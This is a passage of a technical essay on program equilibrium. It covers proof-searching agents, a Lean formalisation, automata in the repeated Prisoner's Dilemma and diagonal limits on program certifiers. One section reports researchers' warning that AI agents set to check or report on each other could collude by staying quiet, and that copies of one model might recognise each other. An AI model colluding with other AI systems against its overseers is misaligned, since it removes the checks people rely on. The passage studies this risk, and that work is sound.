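DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1 for every budget, as long as both agents have the same one. The result is specific to this proof system, and a system that treats the actions differently would need its own argument.

### Checking the theory by computer

Duclaux and colleagues formalised their results in the proof checker Lean. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, language models wrote most of the code, and Lean checked every proof. To understand what the theorems mean, a reader has to examine only ten basic definitions.

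About 96,000 of these lines concern an assumption by Critch and colleagues that the system can verify its own proofs in a limited number of symbols. They took this number to be proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16. This is still enough for two DupocBots to cooperate, because the argument can use a much smaller inner limit on proof length than √*k*. But the bound is very loose. Ignoring constants, it allows 10³² symbols to verify a 100-symbol proof. The number actually needed may be far lower, but the result gives no practical estimate of how large *k* must be.

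The project also corrected an error about DIMCID, an agent that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues, who defined it, thought it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large budget, it defects against everyone. A proof that DIMCID defects also proves the "if … then" statement, because its "if" part is then false. DIMCID would find that proof and defect, so by the bounded theorem it does defect. Specialists in these agents had mispredicted one from a few lines of code, which suggests that reading such code is not enough to predict what an agent will do.

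### Proving that a search failed

When DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Both statements are true, but neither has a proof within the budget, so both searches fail. Each agent's action depends on the failure of its own search, and such a failure can be hard to prove.

In principle, the system can always prove that a search failed, since only finitely many strings are involved. Duclaux and colleagues show that the proof does not always fit within the budget of the search itself. They use another contrary agent:

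```
AntiBot_k(opponent):
    look for a proof, at most k symbols long,
        that AntiBot_k(AntiBot_k) plays D
    if there is one:  play C
    otherwise:        play D
```

When an agent's search with budget *k* fails, there may be no proof of at most *k* symbols that shows what the agent does as a result. AntiBot playing against itself is an example. If its search succeeded, it would have proved that it plays D, but it would play C. This is impossible in a system that proves only true statements, so the search fails and AntiBot plays D. If there were a proof of at most *k* symbols that AntiBot plays D, the search would have found it, so no such proof exists.

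How far such a proof must exceed *k* in length is closely related to how hard it is for a system to prove that it has no short contradiction. If the system had a contradiction of somewhat fewer than *k* symbols, it could prove anything with a few more symbols, so every search with budget *k* would succeed. A proof that one such search failed can therefore be extended by a few lines to show that the system has no contradiction of up to about *k* symbols.

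Logicians have studied the length of these consistency proofs since the 1970s. According to Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that a system needs at least *n*^ε symbols to prove that it has no contradiction of length *n*, for some fixed ε > 0. A later result raised this lower bound to about *n*/log² *n* for one proof system. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) credits Pudlák with showing that, for many natural systems, the length of the shortest such proof is at most polynomial in *n*.

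These bounds leave open whether a proof of about *n* symbols exists. For *n* = 1 million, *n*/log² *n* is about 2,500, while a polynomial upper bound such as *n*² would be a trillion. The upper bound is far below the number of strings in a full search, so an agent with a polynomially larger budget could prove some failures that an agent with the same budget might not.

A stronger proof system would also help. If agent 1's system has the consistency of agent 2's system as an axiom, agent 1 can rule out contradictions of length *n* in about log *n* symbols. Only one agent can have this advantage, because two consistent systems cannot each prove the other's consistency. Pudlák conjectures that if an agent's system is sufficiently weaker than its opponent's, no proof of length polynomial in *n* is enough. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) notes that any proof in the weaker system would then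 be much longer than the contradictions it rules out. Proving this conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP.

### The pairings that remain undecided

Duclaux and colleagues examined 12 programs, which form 78 pairings, including each program against itself. They determined the outcome of 69 pairings for all large budgets. The outcomes of the other nine depend on whether a proof that some search failed fits within the budget. Four of these nine involve DupocBot, and the other five involve CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates".

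One of the undecided opponents is CupodTrollBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent's code is identical to CupodBot's. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. The search fails against DupocBot, so CupodTrollBot cooperates at every budget. DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove, within its own budget, that CupodTrollBot's search fails. If it can, both agents get 2. Otherwise, DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets −1.

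DupocBot may even have trouble predicting itself. An agent called DBot simulates its opponent against an unconditional defector and defects only if the opponent cooperates in that simulation. DupocBot defects against an unconditional defector, so DBot cooperates with it. To cooperate in return, DupocBot must prove that its own proof search against the defector fails, and nobody knows whether that proof fits the budget.

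The same difficulty affects PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to correct a weakness of FairBot. FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, although it could get a payoff of 3 by defecting against them. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against an unconditional defector. For an opponent like FairBot, the second condition requires a proof that a search fails. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot looks for this proof in a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. In the bounded version by Duclaux and colleagues, both searches use the same system and budget, so whether two of these PrudentBots cooperate with each other is undecided.

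These questions are easier in one respect when proof searches have no budget, because Barasz and colleagues give an algorithm that determines the outcome for any two agents in a class that includes FairBot and PrudentBot. Nobody could run those agents, since their searches may never end. Budgets turn them into programs that always stop, so in principle one could settle every pairing by completing the searches. In practice the searches are far too long, and no known method settles every bounded pairing without them.

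An agent's author can avoid some of these difficulties by not making cooperation depend on a failed search. CupodTrollBot could instead compare its opponent's text with CupodBot's. It would still play the same actions, but with a large enough budget, DupocBot could prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates by following the comparison, and would cooperate in return.

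## Does an agent gain by letting others check its limits?

Knowing a limit on an agent's memory can be enough to predict what the agent will do. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds and both know the number of rounds. In round 100 neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Neyman's survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* notes that every equilibrium of this game leads to mutual defection in all rounds. But an agent can only treat round 100 differently if it can tell when it has reached round 100.

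### Too few states to count the rounds

Economists model agents with limited memory as finite automata, which have a fixed number of states, like the four-state and five-state agents in the earlier example. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for each move it may have to copy.

Two tit-for-tat players earn 200 each over 100 rounds. The only way to earn more against tit-for-tat is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 201. Any earlier defection gains 1 and then loses at least 2.

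This plan needs at least 100 states. While the opponent keeps cooperating, the agent's next state depends only on its current state. If the agent were in the same state in rounds 30 and 70, its moves from round 70 on would repeat its moves from round 30 on. It would then make the same move in round 100 as in round 60, but the plan requires D in round 100 and C in round 60. The same contradiction follows for any two rounds, so the agent must be in a different state in every round. The same plan for *n* rounds needs at least *n* states.

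A certificate of at most 99 states therefore rules the plan out. As a result, two tit-for-tat players are always in equilibrium if the rules admit only automata with at least 2 and fewer than *n* states, according to *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides.

The certificate must also cover what the agent can observe, because an agent doesn't have to count if the referee announces the round number. The opponent's moves can serve as a clock too. If the opponent always defects once in round 50, the agent can wait in one state until then and count only the remaining 50 rounds, which takes 51 states in all. Also, 99 states is very little memory. A program with six bits of memory has at most 64 states, but a seventh bit allows up to 128, enough to count to 100.

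### Cooperation under much higher limits

Agents that can count the rounds may still cooperate, as Neyman first proved in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). For any whole number *k*, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both agents' limits lie between the *k*-th root and the *k*-th power of T, some equilibrium gives payoffs within 1/*k* of those from full cooperation. For *k* = 3 and T = 1,000, the limits could be anywhere from 10 to a billion states, provided that 1,000 rounds is enough for the theorem to apply.

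Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis (1994) extended the result to all limits that grow more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. The slides from the University of Illinois outline their method, which fills up the memory that an agent would need for counting:

1. Each player opens with a random sequence of *d* moves, called its business card.
2. The players spend another *d* rounds evening out the payoffs from this exchange.
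3. They cooperate for a long stretch, and then each plays back a combination of the two cards. They repeat this step until the game ends.
4. If either player makes a wrong move, the other defects from then on.

With *d* = 10, the combination has 1,024 possible values. To also count 1,000 rounds, an agent would need a separate count for each value, or about a million states. An agent limited to 500,000 states could not do both.

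A more general theorem in Neyman's survey requires a low memory limit for only one player. In long games, it holds if that player's memory, in bits, is small compared with the number of rounds, however much memory the other player has. A single certified agent can therefore make cooperation an equilibrium, although mutual defection remains one too.

The limit still has to be low by the standards of ordinary software. In a 100-round game, an agent with 100 bits of memory can have a separate state for every possible history of its opponent's moves. If both agents' limits are that high, they exclude no strategy, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome. A program with a megabyte of memory has eight million bits, so certifying that limit could help only in games longer than about eight million rounds. Limits on program length seem to work similarly. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted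 Turing Machines* cites a result by Lacote that players can sustain cooperation in a finitely repeated game only if the shortest description of one player's strategy is substantially smaller than the number of rounds.

### When memory has a price

So far, players have had no reason to use fewer states than the limit allows. In Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986), they do. The game repeats forever, and each player wants the highest average payoff and, among the machines that achieve it, the one with the fewest states.

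A machine that cooperates until its opponent defects, and then defects forever, needs two states. When two such machines meet, neither ever enters the second state, so each owner can save a state by removing the punishment. The other player can then defect freely. Rubinstein proved that no solution gives the players 2 each, the payoff from constant cooperation. They can both defect forever, or they can take turns defecting while the other cooperates, as long as both average more than 0. With equal turns, each averages 1. The threat of punishment survives when they take turns because the machines also use the punishment states in normal play.

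Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, found that the full range of payoffs becomes possible again if using memory lowers a player's payoff and players may choose their automata at random. A certificate of an upper limit does not penalize unused states. But if every extra state makes the proof longer, whoever writes the proof has some reason to leave out threats that the agent expects never to carry out.

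### Finding the best reply

An opponent that knows an agent's automaton still has to work out its best response. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, showed that this takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed. With two players, the task is to find the cycle of states with the highest average payoff. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating forever averages 2, alternating between defection and cooperation averages 1, and defecting forever averages 0. Gilboa also showed that the problem becomes hard when the number of players can grow; ten opponents with ten states each have ten billion joint states.

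*The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* (Ben-Porath, 1990) shows that finding a best response is hard, even with two players, if the opponent does not know which automaton it faces. The problem can again be solved in polynomial time if the number of automata the agent might be using is known in advance, for example because the agent can have only a certain number of states. A certified limit provides this information, but the number of possibilities can be enormous. With two moves, there are up to 128 automata with two states and about 1.6 billion with five, though many of these differ only in how their states are labelled.

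### Games in which predictability loses

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. An agent loses every round if its opponent can work out its next move.

In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, a 1991 working paper published in a journal in 1993, Elchanan Ben-Porath calculated how much larger an automaton must be to exploit another. If the smaller player picks one automaton and sticks to it, the larger player can use an automaton that first identifies its opponent and then wins every round. Against an unknown automaton with two states, 256 states are enough. Against one with five, 7.8 billion are enough, and an automaton of that size needs only 33 bits of memory.

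The smaller player can defend itself by choosing its automaton at random. It might toss a coin *n* times, build an *n*-state automaton that repeats the sequence, and keep the sequence secret. An opponent that can store all *n* tosses wins every round after the first cycle, but storing them takes more than 2ⁿ states. Ben-Porath proved that if the opponent's size grows more slowly than exponentially in *n*, its advantage shrinks to zero as *n* increases. An agent with a million states, or 20 bits of memory, is therefore fairly safe from opponents with much less than a million bits.

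This defence fails in a program game because the opponent can read the agent's code, which includes the sequence. The agent has to toss its coin during the match instead. Even an opponent that knows the entire program and its certified time limit can then guess only half of the moves. In matching pennies, a certificate therefore does no harm to an agent that has a private source of randomness. An agent without such a source loses every round to any opponent with enough computing power to run it.

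### The agent that can simulate its predictor

In other games, the weaker player benefits from being predictable. Gilboa and Samet, in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, showed that a player limited to finite automata can sometimes "blackmail" an opponent without limits. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which this can happen. A human and an agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. If the agent simulates the human and then picks the best reply, the human can write 9, and the agent will write 1.

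*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* credits Gary Drescher with a related puzzle based on Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. In Drescher's version, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor.

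The agent can therefore simulate the predictor and learn what is in the closed box. Whatever it finds, it gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The predictor cannot simulate the agent in full, but it can follow this short argument and predict that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty and the agent gets only $1,000. An agent too weak to run the simulation might have taken one box and received $1 million.

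One reply is that the agent should decide quickly, using only a small part of its computing power, so that the predictor can follow its reasoning. *Predictable Exploration* describes a way to do this. A reasoning program runs briefly and chooses a policy, a rule for acting on whatever the program concludes after running much longer. The short run cannot simulate the predictor, but it may establish that agents committed to taking only one box find it full. It is hard to decide how early to fix the policy, because a program that has barely started may choose badly. In Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, an adjustable parameter determines when the policy is fixed.

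A second reply applies when the game repeats and the predictor learns from the agent's past choices. The agent can then discover that taking one box now leads the predictor to fill that box in later rounds. This does not help against a predictor that reads only the agent's code.

In a program game, the author can solve the problem before the match by submitting a one-line program that takes only the closed box. The author could also certify a time limit too short for simulating the predictor, but this removes only the temptation, and the predictor still needs to see that the code takes one box. A limit on the whole agent would also restrict its other work, so it would be better to limit only the part that makes this decision.

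### Eight programs that read each other

Duclaux and colleagues tested whether agents that read each other's code end up cooperating. Their main experiment used eight programs for a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two always make the same move, four simulate the opponent against other programs, and the last two are DupocBot and CupodBot, which search for proofs. The researchers worked out the result of every pairing and then computed the equilibria, in which players may choose their programs at random. They found 21 extreme equilibria, from which one can build all the others by mixing. These fall into three groups:

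| Group | How often both cooperate | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | always | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 11 times in 18 | 1.5 |
| Mutual defection | never | 0 |

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9. No other program appears in all of them.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated random matches in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common, to see which group a population would reach. Every population ended in full cooperation. In some, only DupocBot survived, but in most it shared the population with the unconditional cooperator and a program that cooperates with any program that cooperates with the unconditional cooperator. Defectors can invade a population of unconditional cooperators, but none of the eight programs can earn more against DupocBot than DupocBot does.

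The result held up fairly well when the researchers changed their assumptions. With ten programs instead of eight, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. The outcomes of two of the original pairings depend on whether a proof fits within DupocBot's budget, which is still unsolved. The researchers assumed in the main experiment that it does not fit. When they assumed that it does, the figure was 95.9%. But the payoffs do not account for computation, and DupocBot's full search would require a prohibitive amount.

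### Seeing only part of the opponent

In a second experiment, the programs received only partial information about each other. Each was given the probability that it was facing each of the eight programs, and cooperated if the programs it would cooperate with had a high enough total probability. A program's caution was the total probability it required. The researchers measured transparency on a scale from 0, where the information reveals nothing about the opponent, to 1, where it identifies the opponent exactly.

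Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With a caution of 0.8 and information based on the programs' behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency. In a few cases at low transparency, populations cycled without settling. Under the opposite assumption about the unsolved pairings, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but no single threshold remained.

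Duclaux and colleagues also proved that some information about an opponent's program is useless. Suppose each player can always swap its program for one that makes a different move but looks the same to the opponent. Then the pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises, lead to the same outcomes as if the programs had no information about each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means mutual defection.

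An opponent that sees only a certified time limit can't tell whether the agent will cooperate, because "always cooperate" and "always defect" can both carry a certificate of ten steps. In a single round, the limit helps only an opponent that can also read or run the code. The memory limits in the repeated game differ because they rule out certain plans on their own.

### Cooperation against the people the agents serve

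Developers sometimes want AI agents not to cooperate with each other. In some safety methods, one AI system looks for errors in another's arguments or reports its misbehaviour. If each agent is tempted to report the other, but both prefer that neither does, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating means keeping quiet. Duclaux and colleagues call this collusion and warn that greater transparency between the agents could encourage it. They expect the same effect in the most advanced language models, but their evidence comes from programs a few lines long.

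An overseer may therefore want to check certificates without sharing them with the other agents. This would not prevent collusion between agents that can recognise each other in some other way, for example because they know they are copies of the same model.

### Would agents volunteer certificates?

None of this work tests whether agents would choose to be checked. In the experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, a designer sets the level of transparency, and in the work on automata, the rules of the game impose the limits. But the payoffs do suggest when an agent's author would volunteer to have it checked.

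In the 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, an author whose opponent has no limits can gain by revealing a certified tit-for-tat program. The opponent's best reply is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last. The author then gets 197 and the opponent 201, whereas both would get 0 if they defected throughout. The author would gain even more by secretly running a program that also defects in the last round. Yue and Mengrui, in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, similarly call the equilibrium of Papadimitriou and Yannakakis "fragile" because a player with a larger automaton can earn more. An opponent who can't check the program that actually plays therefore has little reason to trust an author's promise to stay within a limit.

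An author who plans to defect has no reason to reveal it, so opponents may treat a missing certificate as a sign that an agent will defect. If they defect against every uncertified agent, the author of a cooperative agent loses up to 2 points in a single-round match by not having a certificate, and should be willing to get one if the burden is smaller than that loss.

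## Which programs are lost when every agent must be certified?

An author may be unable to get a certificate for an agent, either because no proof of the agent's limit exists or because nobody can find one. The author can then try to write a different program that computes the same function. A program's function is what it does on every input, which here means the action it plays against each opponent. Many programs compute the same function. If a rule excludes one of them but admits another, the author can keep the agent's behavior by rewriting the program. If the rule excludes all of them, no certified agent can behave that way.

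### A function that no certified agent computes

Suppose that every program in some language stops on every input, and that a machine can print all of the language's programs one after another, as P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on. Let the inputs and outputs be whole numbers, and define

d(n) = Pₙ(n) + 1.

A program can compute d(*n*) by printing the list as far as Pₙ, running Pₙ on *n* and adding 1. It always finishes, because Pₙ does. But no program in the language computes d, because each Pₙ gives the wrong result for the input *n*. If P₅(5) is 12, for example, then d(5) is 13.

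The language also lacks its own interpreter, a program that takes *i* and *n* and outputs Pᵢ(*n*). If the language contained one, a programmer could compute d by giving it *n* for both inputs and adding 1 to the result.

Certified agents form a language of this kind, even if their certificates may state any limit, however large. A machine can go through all pairs of a program and a candidate certificate, and print each program whose certificate passes the check. If every agent comes as a file that contains both its code and its certificate, an agent missing from the list is easy to write:

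```
F(file):
    if the file has no valid certificate:  play D
    otherwise:  run the program in the file on the file itself,
                and play the opposite action
```

As long as the proof system proves only true statements, F always stops, because it runs only programs that stop. But F can't have a valid certificate. If it did, someone could give F its own file, and F would have to play the opposite of what it plays. An agent that runs each certified opponent as F does, but copies its action, can't have a certificate either. Reversing that agent's action would turn it into F, and the proof that it stops would also work for F.

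### A total language that interprets itself

In *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, Brown and Palsberg (2016) wrote a self-interpreter for F-omega, a richly typed language in which every program stops. Many computer scientists had taken the diagonal argument to rule out a self-interpreter for any language with that guarantee. Brown and Palsberg found that F-omega's type checker rejects the step of that argument in which a program takes its own code as input.

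Érdi (2015) describes the set-up in slides also titled *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*. If a program has type τ, its code is data of type Exp τ, and the interpreter turns that data back into something of type τ. The program d would take code of some type Exp τ and return a number, so its type would be Exp τ → number, and its code would have type Exp (Exp τ → number). For d to accept its own code, τ would have to be the same type as Exp τ → number. But that type contains τ as a part, and no finite type can be a part of itself. So d cannot take its own code as input, and the contradiction never arises.

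The result does not contradict the classical theorem. As Ding and Zhang state it in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, the theorem rules out a total function that is universal for all total computable functions, and the F-omega interpreter is not such a function. The definition of a self-interpreter is also fairly weak. Mathematics and Computation's *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016) shows that practically any total language that can encode numbers and pairs has a self-interpreter, but notes that the construction abuses the definition.

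The definition is so easy to meet partly because the translation from program to code happens outside the language, where it can use any amount of computation. For example, the translation could run the program, then pair the result with a number that identifies the program's original text. The "interpreter" would only have to return the first half of the pair.

This does not help an agent in a program game, which receives its opponent as plain text and has to work out the opponent's action from it. Érdi distinguishes the interpreter described above from a reducer, which works through a program's code until it reaches the final result. Greg Brown reports in *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose* that nobody had yet written a reducer for a language of this kind in the language itself. He built one for System T that takes "fuel", an allowance of steps. His reducer is therefore a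 clocked program, which is why it can exist in a language where every program stops.

### Clocks preserve functions

Suppose the rules allow 100*n*² steps against an opponent of *n* characters, and an agent A always stops within this limit, although nobody can prove it. A's programmer can add a clock that stops it after 100*n*² steps. Since A always stops in time, the clocked version takes the same actions, and it can be certified without proving anything about A. So for every function that can be computed within the limit, some certifiable program computes it.

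The clock uses extra steps to count. If the clocked version takes three steps for each step of A, 100*n*² steps become 300*n*², so either the rules should allow for the increase or authors should aim to write programs that finish within a third of the limit.

Here is an agent whose author needs the clock:

```
G(opponent of n characters):
    test whether each of the first n even numbers above 2
        is the sum of two primes
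    if one of them is not:  loop forever
    otherwise:              play C
```

If Goldbach's conjecture is true, G always stops, and a certificate for G would have to prove the conjecture. A version of G that has enough time for *n* tests and plays C if its clock runs out will play C against everyone, and its certificate needs no number theory.

Clocks also show how long the function d takes to compute. Most total languages can express huge time limits. In a language whose only loops repeat a fixed number of times, one loop can double a number, a loop around it can compute 2ⁿ, and a third can compute a tower of *n* twos. For *n* = 5, this tower has 19,729 digits. If a program computed d within a limit that the language could express, a clocked version of it would usually belong to the language, but no program in the language computes d. So every program for d exceeds each of these limits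 on some inputs. Nobody could wait that long, so a practical programmer loses nothing by not having d.

A fixed limit of 100*n*² excludes every function that takes longer than that to compute. These functions are less exotic, and some are useful.

### No list of exactly the fast programs

Since the clocked programs already cover every function, a rule-maker might hope to admit the unclocked fast programs too. For polynomial time, Petr Hájek proved in 1979 that no mechanical list can contain all of these programs and no others. Spector (2011), in *Polynomial Turing machines*, rediscovered essentially the same proof while answering a question on a mailing list. For any program *e* that takes a number as input, he builds this one:

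```
T_e(input of length n):
    run e on 0, then on 1, then on 2, and so on, for n steps in all
    if the last of these steps finished one of the runs:  wait 2ⁿ steps
    stop
```

If *e* stops on every input, its runs keep finishing, so T_e waits 2ⁿ steps for infinitely many values of *n* and does not run in polynomial time. If *e* runs forever on some input, the sequence of runs never gets past that input. From some length on, T_e never waits and takes a number of steps roughly proportional to *n*.

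So T_e runs in polynomial time exactly when *e* fails to stop on some input. With a list of all polynomial-time programs, we could confirm that *e* fails to stop by waiting for T_e to appear. But *e* might ignore its input and run some machine M. It then fails to stop exactly when M never halts, and no procedure can confirm that for every M.

T_e always stops, so the list would still be impossible even if every program were guaranteed in advance to stop. Hájek's result is stronger, because even a device that correctly answered every halting question could not separate the polynomial-time programs from the rest. Spector quotes Hájek's remark that the same holds for linear and quadratic time.

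Naming one explicit limit doesn't help much. In *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Gajser (2013) shows that no procedure can decide which machines with several tapes, one of which holds the input, obey a given limit that always allows at least *n* + 1 steps. If a machine breaks an explicit limit, running it on enough inputs will reveal the violation. If every machine that obeys the limit had a certificate, searching for a violation and a certificate at the same time would therefore decide the question. So no system of certificates can cover every machine that obeys a limit of *n* + 1 steps.

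Gajser found an exception for machines with a single tape, which have to move back and forth between their input and their notes. A procedure can check whether such a machine stays within a limit like 5*n* + 3, or almost any reasonable limit that grows more slowly than *n* log *n*. But within these limits, one-tape machines can answer only the yes-or-no questions that finite automata can, so an agent this simple could not tell whether the brackets in its opponent's code match.

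A list that covers every *problem* solvable in polynomial time is much easier to produce. Antonelli, Dal Lago and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Error Bounded Polytime Algorithms Through Arithmetical Theories*, describe a list of all programs that consist of a loop of simple instructions repeated a polynomial number of times. These programs are all fast, anyone can recognise them from their text, and the list includes at least one solution to every yes-or-no problem solvable in polynomial time.

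A clock may not be enough to certify agents that toss coins. The rules might require such an agent to play one action at least two times in three against each opponent, and a clock enforces only the time limit. Antonelli and colleagues describe it as an open question whether any mechanical list of fast coin-tossing programs covers exactly the problems that fast programs meeting this requirement can solve. Most complexity theorists expect that each of these problems also has a fast solution without coins, in which case such a list exists.

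One suggestion in the meantime is to admit programs whose reliability can be proved in some fixed system. A fairly weak system of arithmetic can prove the reliability of a well-known randomized test for whether two circuits compute the same polynomial. This is one of the few problems for which we know a fast randomized method but no fast deterministic one.

### Longer programs

A total language may be able to express a function but have no short program for it. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that there is no computable limit on how much longer its programs can be than those in an unrestricted language. *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) uses a factor of 2^(2ⁿ) as an example. For any total language L, some function can be written in L, but its shortest program there is longer by this factor than its shortest program in PCF, a small language with unrestricted recursion.

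The diagonal argument gives a proof. Choose any fast-growing computable function B and a number *m*, and list the programs in L with at most B(*m*) characters. Define g(*n*) as the output of the *n*th program on the list when run on *n*, plus 1. If *n* is larger than the number of programs on the list, let g(*n*) be 0.

1. No program in L with at most B(*m*) characters computes g, since each gives a wrong result for its own number.
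2. Some longer program in L does compute g, because g differs from 0 on only finitely many inputs and a table can list them all.
3. In an unrestricted language, a program for g needs only an interpreter for L, the rule for B, and the number *m*. Only *m* changes, and it takes few digits to write, so for large *m* the whole program has fewer than *m* characters.

The gap is therefore between fewer than *m* characters and more than B(*m*). *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* explains that a program in a total language must contain the proof that it stops, while in an unrestricted language the proof stays outside the program. Proof-carrying code also keeps the proof outside the program, but the agent's file must include both, so Blum's theorem applies to the length of the whole file.

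With a fixed time limit, this affects only programs that are too slow anyway, because a short program that meets the limit has a clocked version that is only a fixed number of characters longer. The short program for g is extremely slow because it searches through every program of up to B(*m*) characters. If L could briefly express a time limit long enough for it to finish, a clocked copy would usually be a short program for g in L, which the first step rules out.

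### Slower algorithms

Restricted languages can also lose efficient ways of computing a function. The minimum of two numbers is an example. One method subtracts 1 from both numbers until one reaches 0. For 1 and 1,000, this takes a single round.

In primitive recursion, a loop must fix its number of passes before it starts and then complete them all. If a loop finds the minimum of two numbers by counting down the first, it is quick for min(1, 1000) but needs 1,000 passes for min(1000, 1). If it counts down the second, min(1, 1000) is the slow case. Loïc Colson proved in 1991 that no arrangement of loops avoids this. According to Moschovakis, it follows that any program that faithfully follows a primitive recursive definition of the minimum takes at least 1,000 steps on one of these two inputs.

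Moschovakis proved a similar limit for computing the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Some methods, such as Stein's, take a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the inputs, and primitive recursive algorithms that start from the same basic operations cannot match that speed. Moschovakis left the question open for Euclid's algorithm, which uses division with remainder.

The loss comes from loops that cannot end early, and a small change to the language fixes it. Patrou and Valarcher's *A representation theorem for primitive recursive algorithms* adds an instruction for leaving a loop early. If an algorithm computes a primitive recursive function, and its running time is also primitive recursive, the extended language has a program for it that is equally fast up to a constant factor. A clocked program already works this way, since it can run for up to T steps but stops as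 soon as it has an answer. An author can therefore certify a limit and still use the quick method for computing the minimum.

### Building the program that a certifier misses

Pérez-Acle shows how to find a safe program that a given certifier will never approve. Let V be the certifier's checking program, and suppose that V is sound, meaning that it never accepts a certificate for an unsafe program. The missing program, Q, uses a copy of V and of its own code:

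```
Q:
    for c = 0, 1, 2, …:
        if V accepts c as a certificate that Q is safe:
            open the safe
```

If V accepted any certificate for Q, Q would find it and open the safe, so V would have certified an unsafe program. Since V is sound, it accepts no certificate for Q. Q therefore searches forever and never opens the safe, so it is a safe program without a certificate.

Q consists of V and a few fixed lines, so a certifier of *n* bits misses a safe program that is only a constant number of bits longer than the certifier. Pérez-Acle built Q for four sound certifiers of 64 to 409 characters, adding 938 to 949 characters to each. None of the certifiers approved its own Q, and none of the four programs opened the safe in 100,000 steps.

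Adding Q to the approved programs as a special case produces a new certifier, which misses a different program. Adding any finite number of exceptions still produces a certifier, so the list can never be completed this way.

The same idea works for certificates that an agent always stops. Pérez-Acle's own version for this case has a flaw, since it is supposed to answer after an unsuccessful search, but the search has no end. Limiting the search repairs it:

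```
R(opponent of n characters):
    check the first n candidate certificates
    if V accepts one of them as proof that R always stops:  loop forever
    otherwise:                                              play C
```

If V accepted the 500th candidate, R would loop forever against every opponent of 500 characters or more, and the certificate would be false. So a sound V accepts no candidate, and R cooperates with everyone. R itself never gets a certificate, but adding a clock with a default of C produces a version that plays the same actions and can be certified. Q is just as easy to replace, because a program that does nothing forever behaves the same way and is obviously safe.

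### How much does a simple list refuse?

Pérez-Acle measured how many harmless programs a gatekeeper turns away if it admits only those on a simple, checkable list. He examined every possible model with three, four and five states in a small family of deterministic machines. There are 2,744 such models with three states and 5,153,632 with five. For each of his three rules he used the crudest list he could find:

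| Rule | Models on the list | Share of compliant models admitted, 3 states | 5 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | those with no instruction to open it | 71.9% | 47.3% |
| Do not reveal the secret | those that publish nothing | 35.3% | 10.9% |
| Always answer | those with no cycle of states | 100% | 100% |

None of the lists included a model that broke its rule. Of the three-state models, 1,850 never open the safe, but the first list excluded about 520 of these because they contain an instruction to open it, even though they never reach that instruction. Larger models have more places for such an instruction, so the list excludes a larger share of them.

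These losses occur because the lists are crude. When models have five states, a gatekeeper can classify every one correctly by following its transitions to see whether the machine ever reaches the forbidden instruction. A gatekeeper for full-scale programs cannot do this in general, but it can still use better lists than these.

Pérez-Acle also tried more careful methods on all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, with two registers and the constants 0 and 1. These methods were never wrong and certified 98.2% of the programs for safety. For confidentiality, they certified only 42.6% of the programs whose behaviour he could establish.

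### Do programmers miss the programs they lose?

Some computer scientists argue that programmers should use total languages anyway. The best-known case is David Turner's, first in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (1995) and later in *Total Functional Programming*. In a functional language, a program is a set of equations, and Turner wants programmers to be able to reason with them as in ordinary algebra. Endless recursion prevents this. Seo (2015), in *Total functional programming*, summarises the problem with the definition

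loop n = 1 + loop n.

If "loop 0" were a number, we could subtract it from both sides of the equation "loop 0 = 1 + loop 0" and conclude that 0 = 1. The algebra fails because "loop 0" never produces a number. In a total language, the compiler rejects the definition, and the equations of every accepted program are safe to use.

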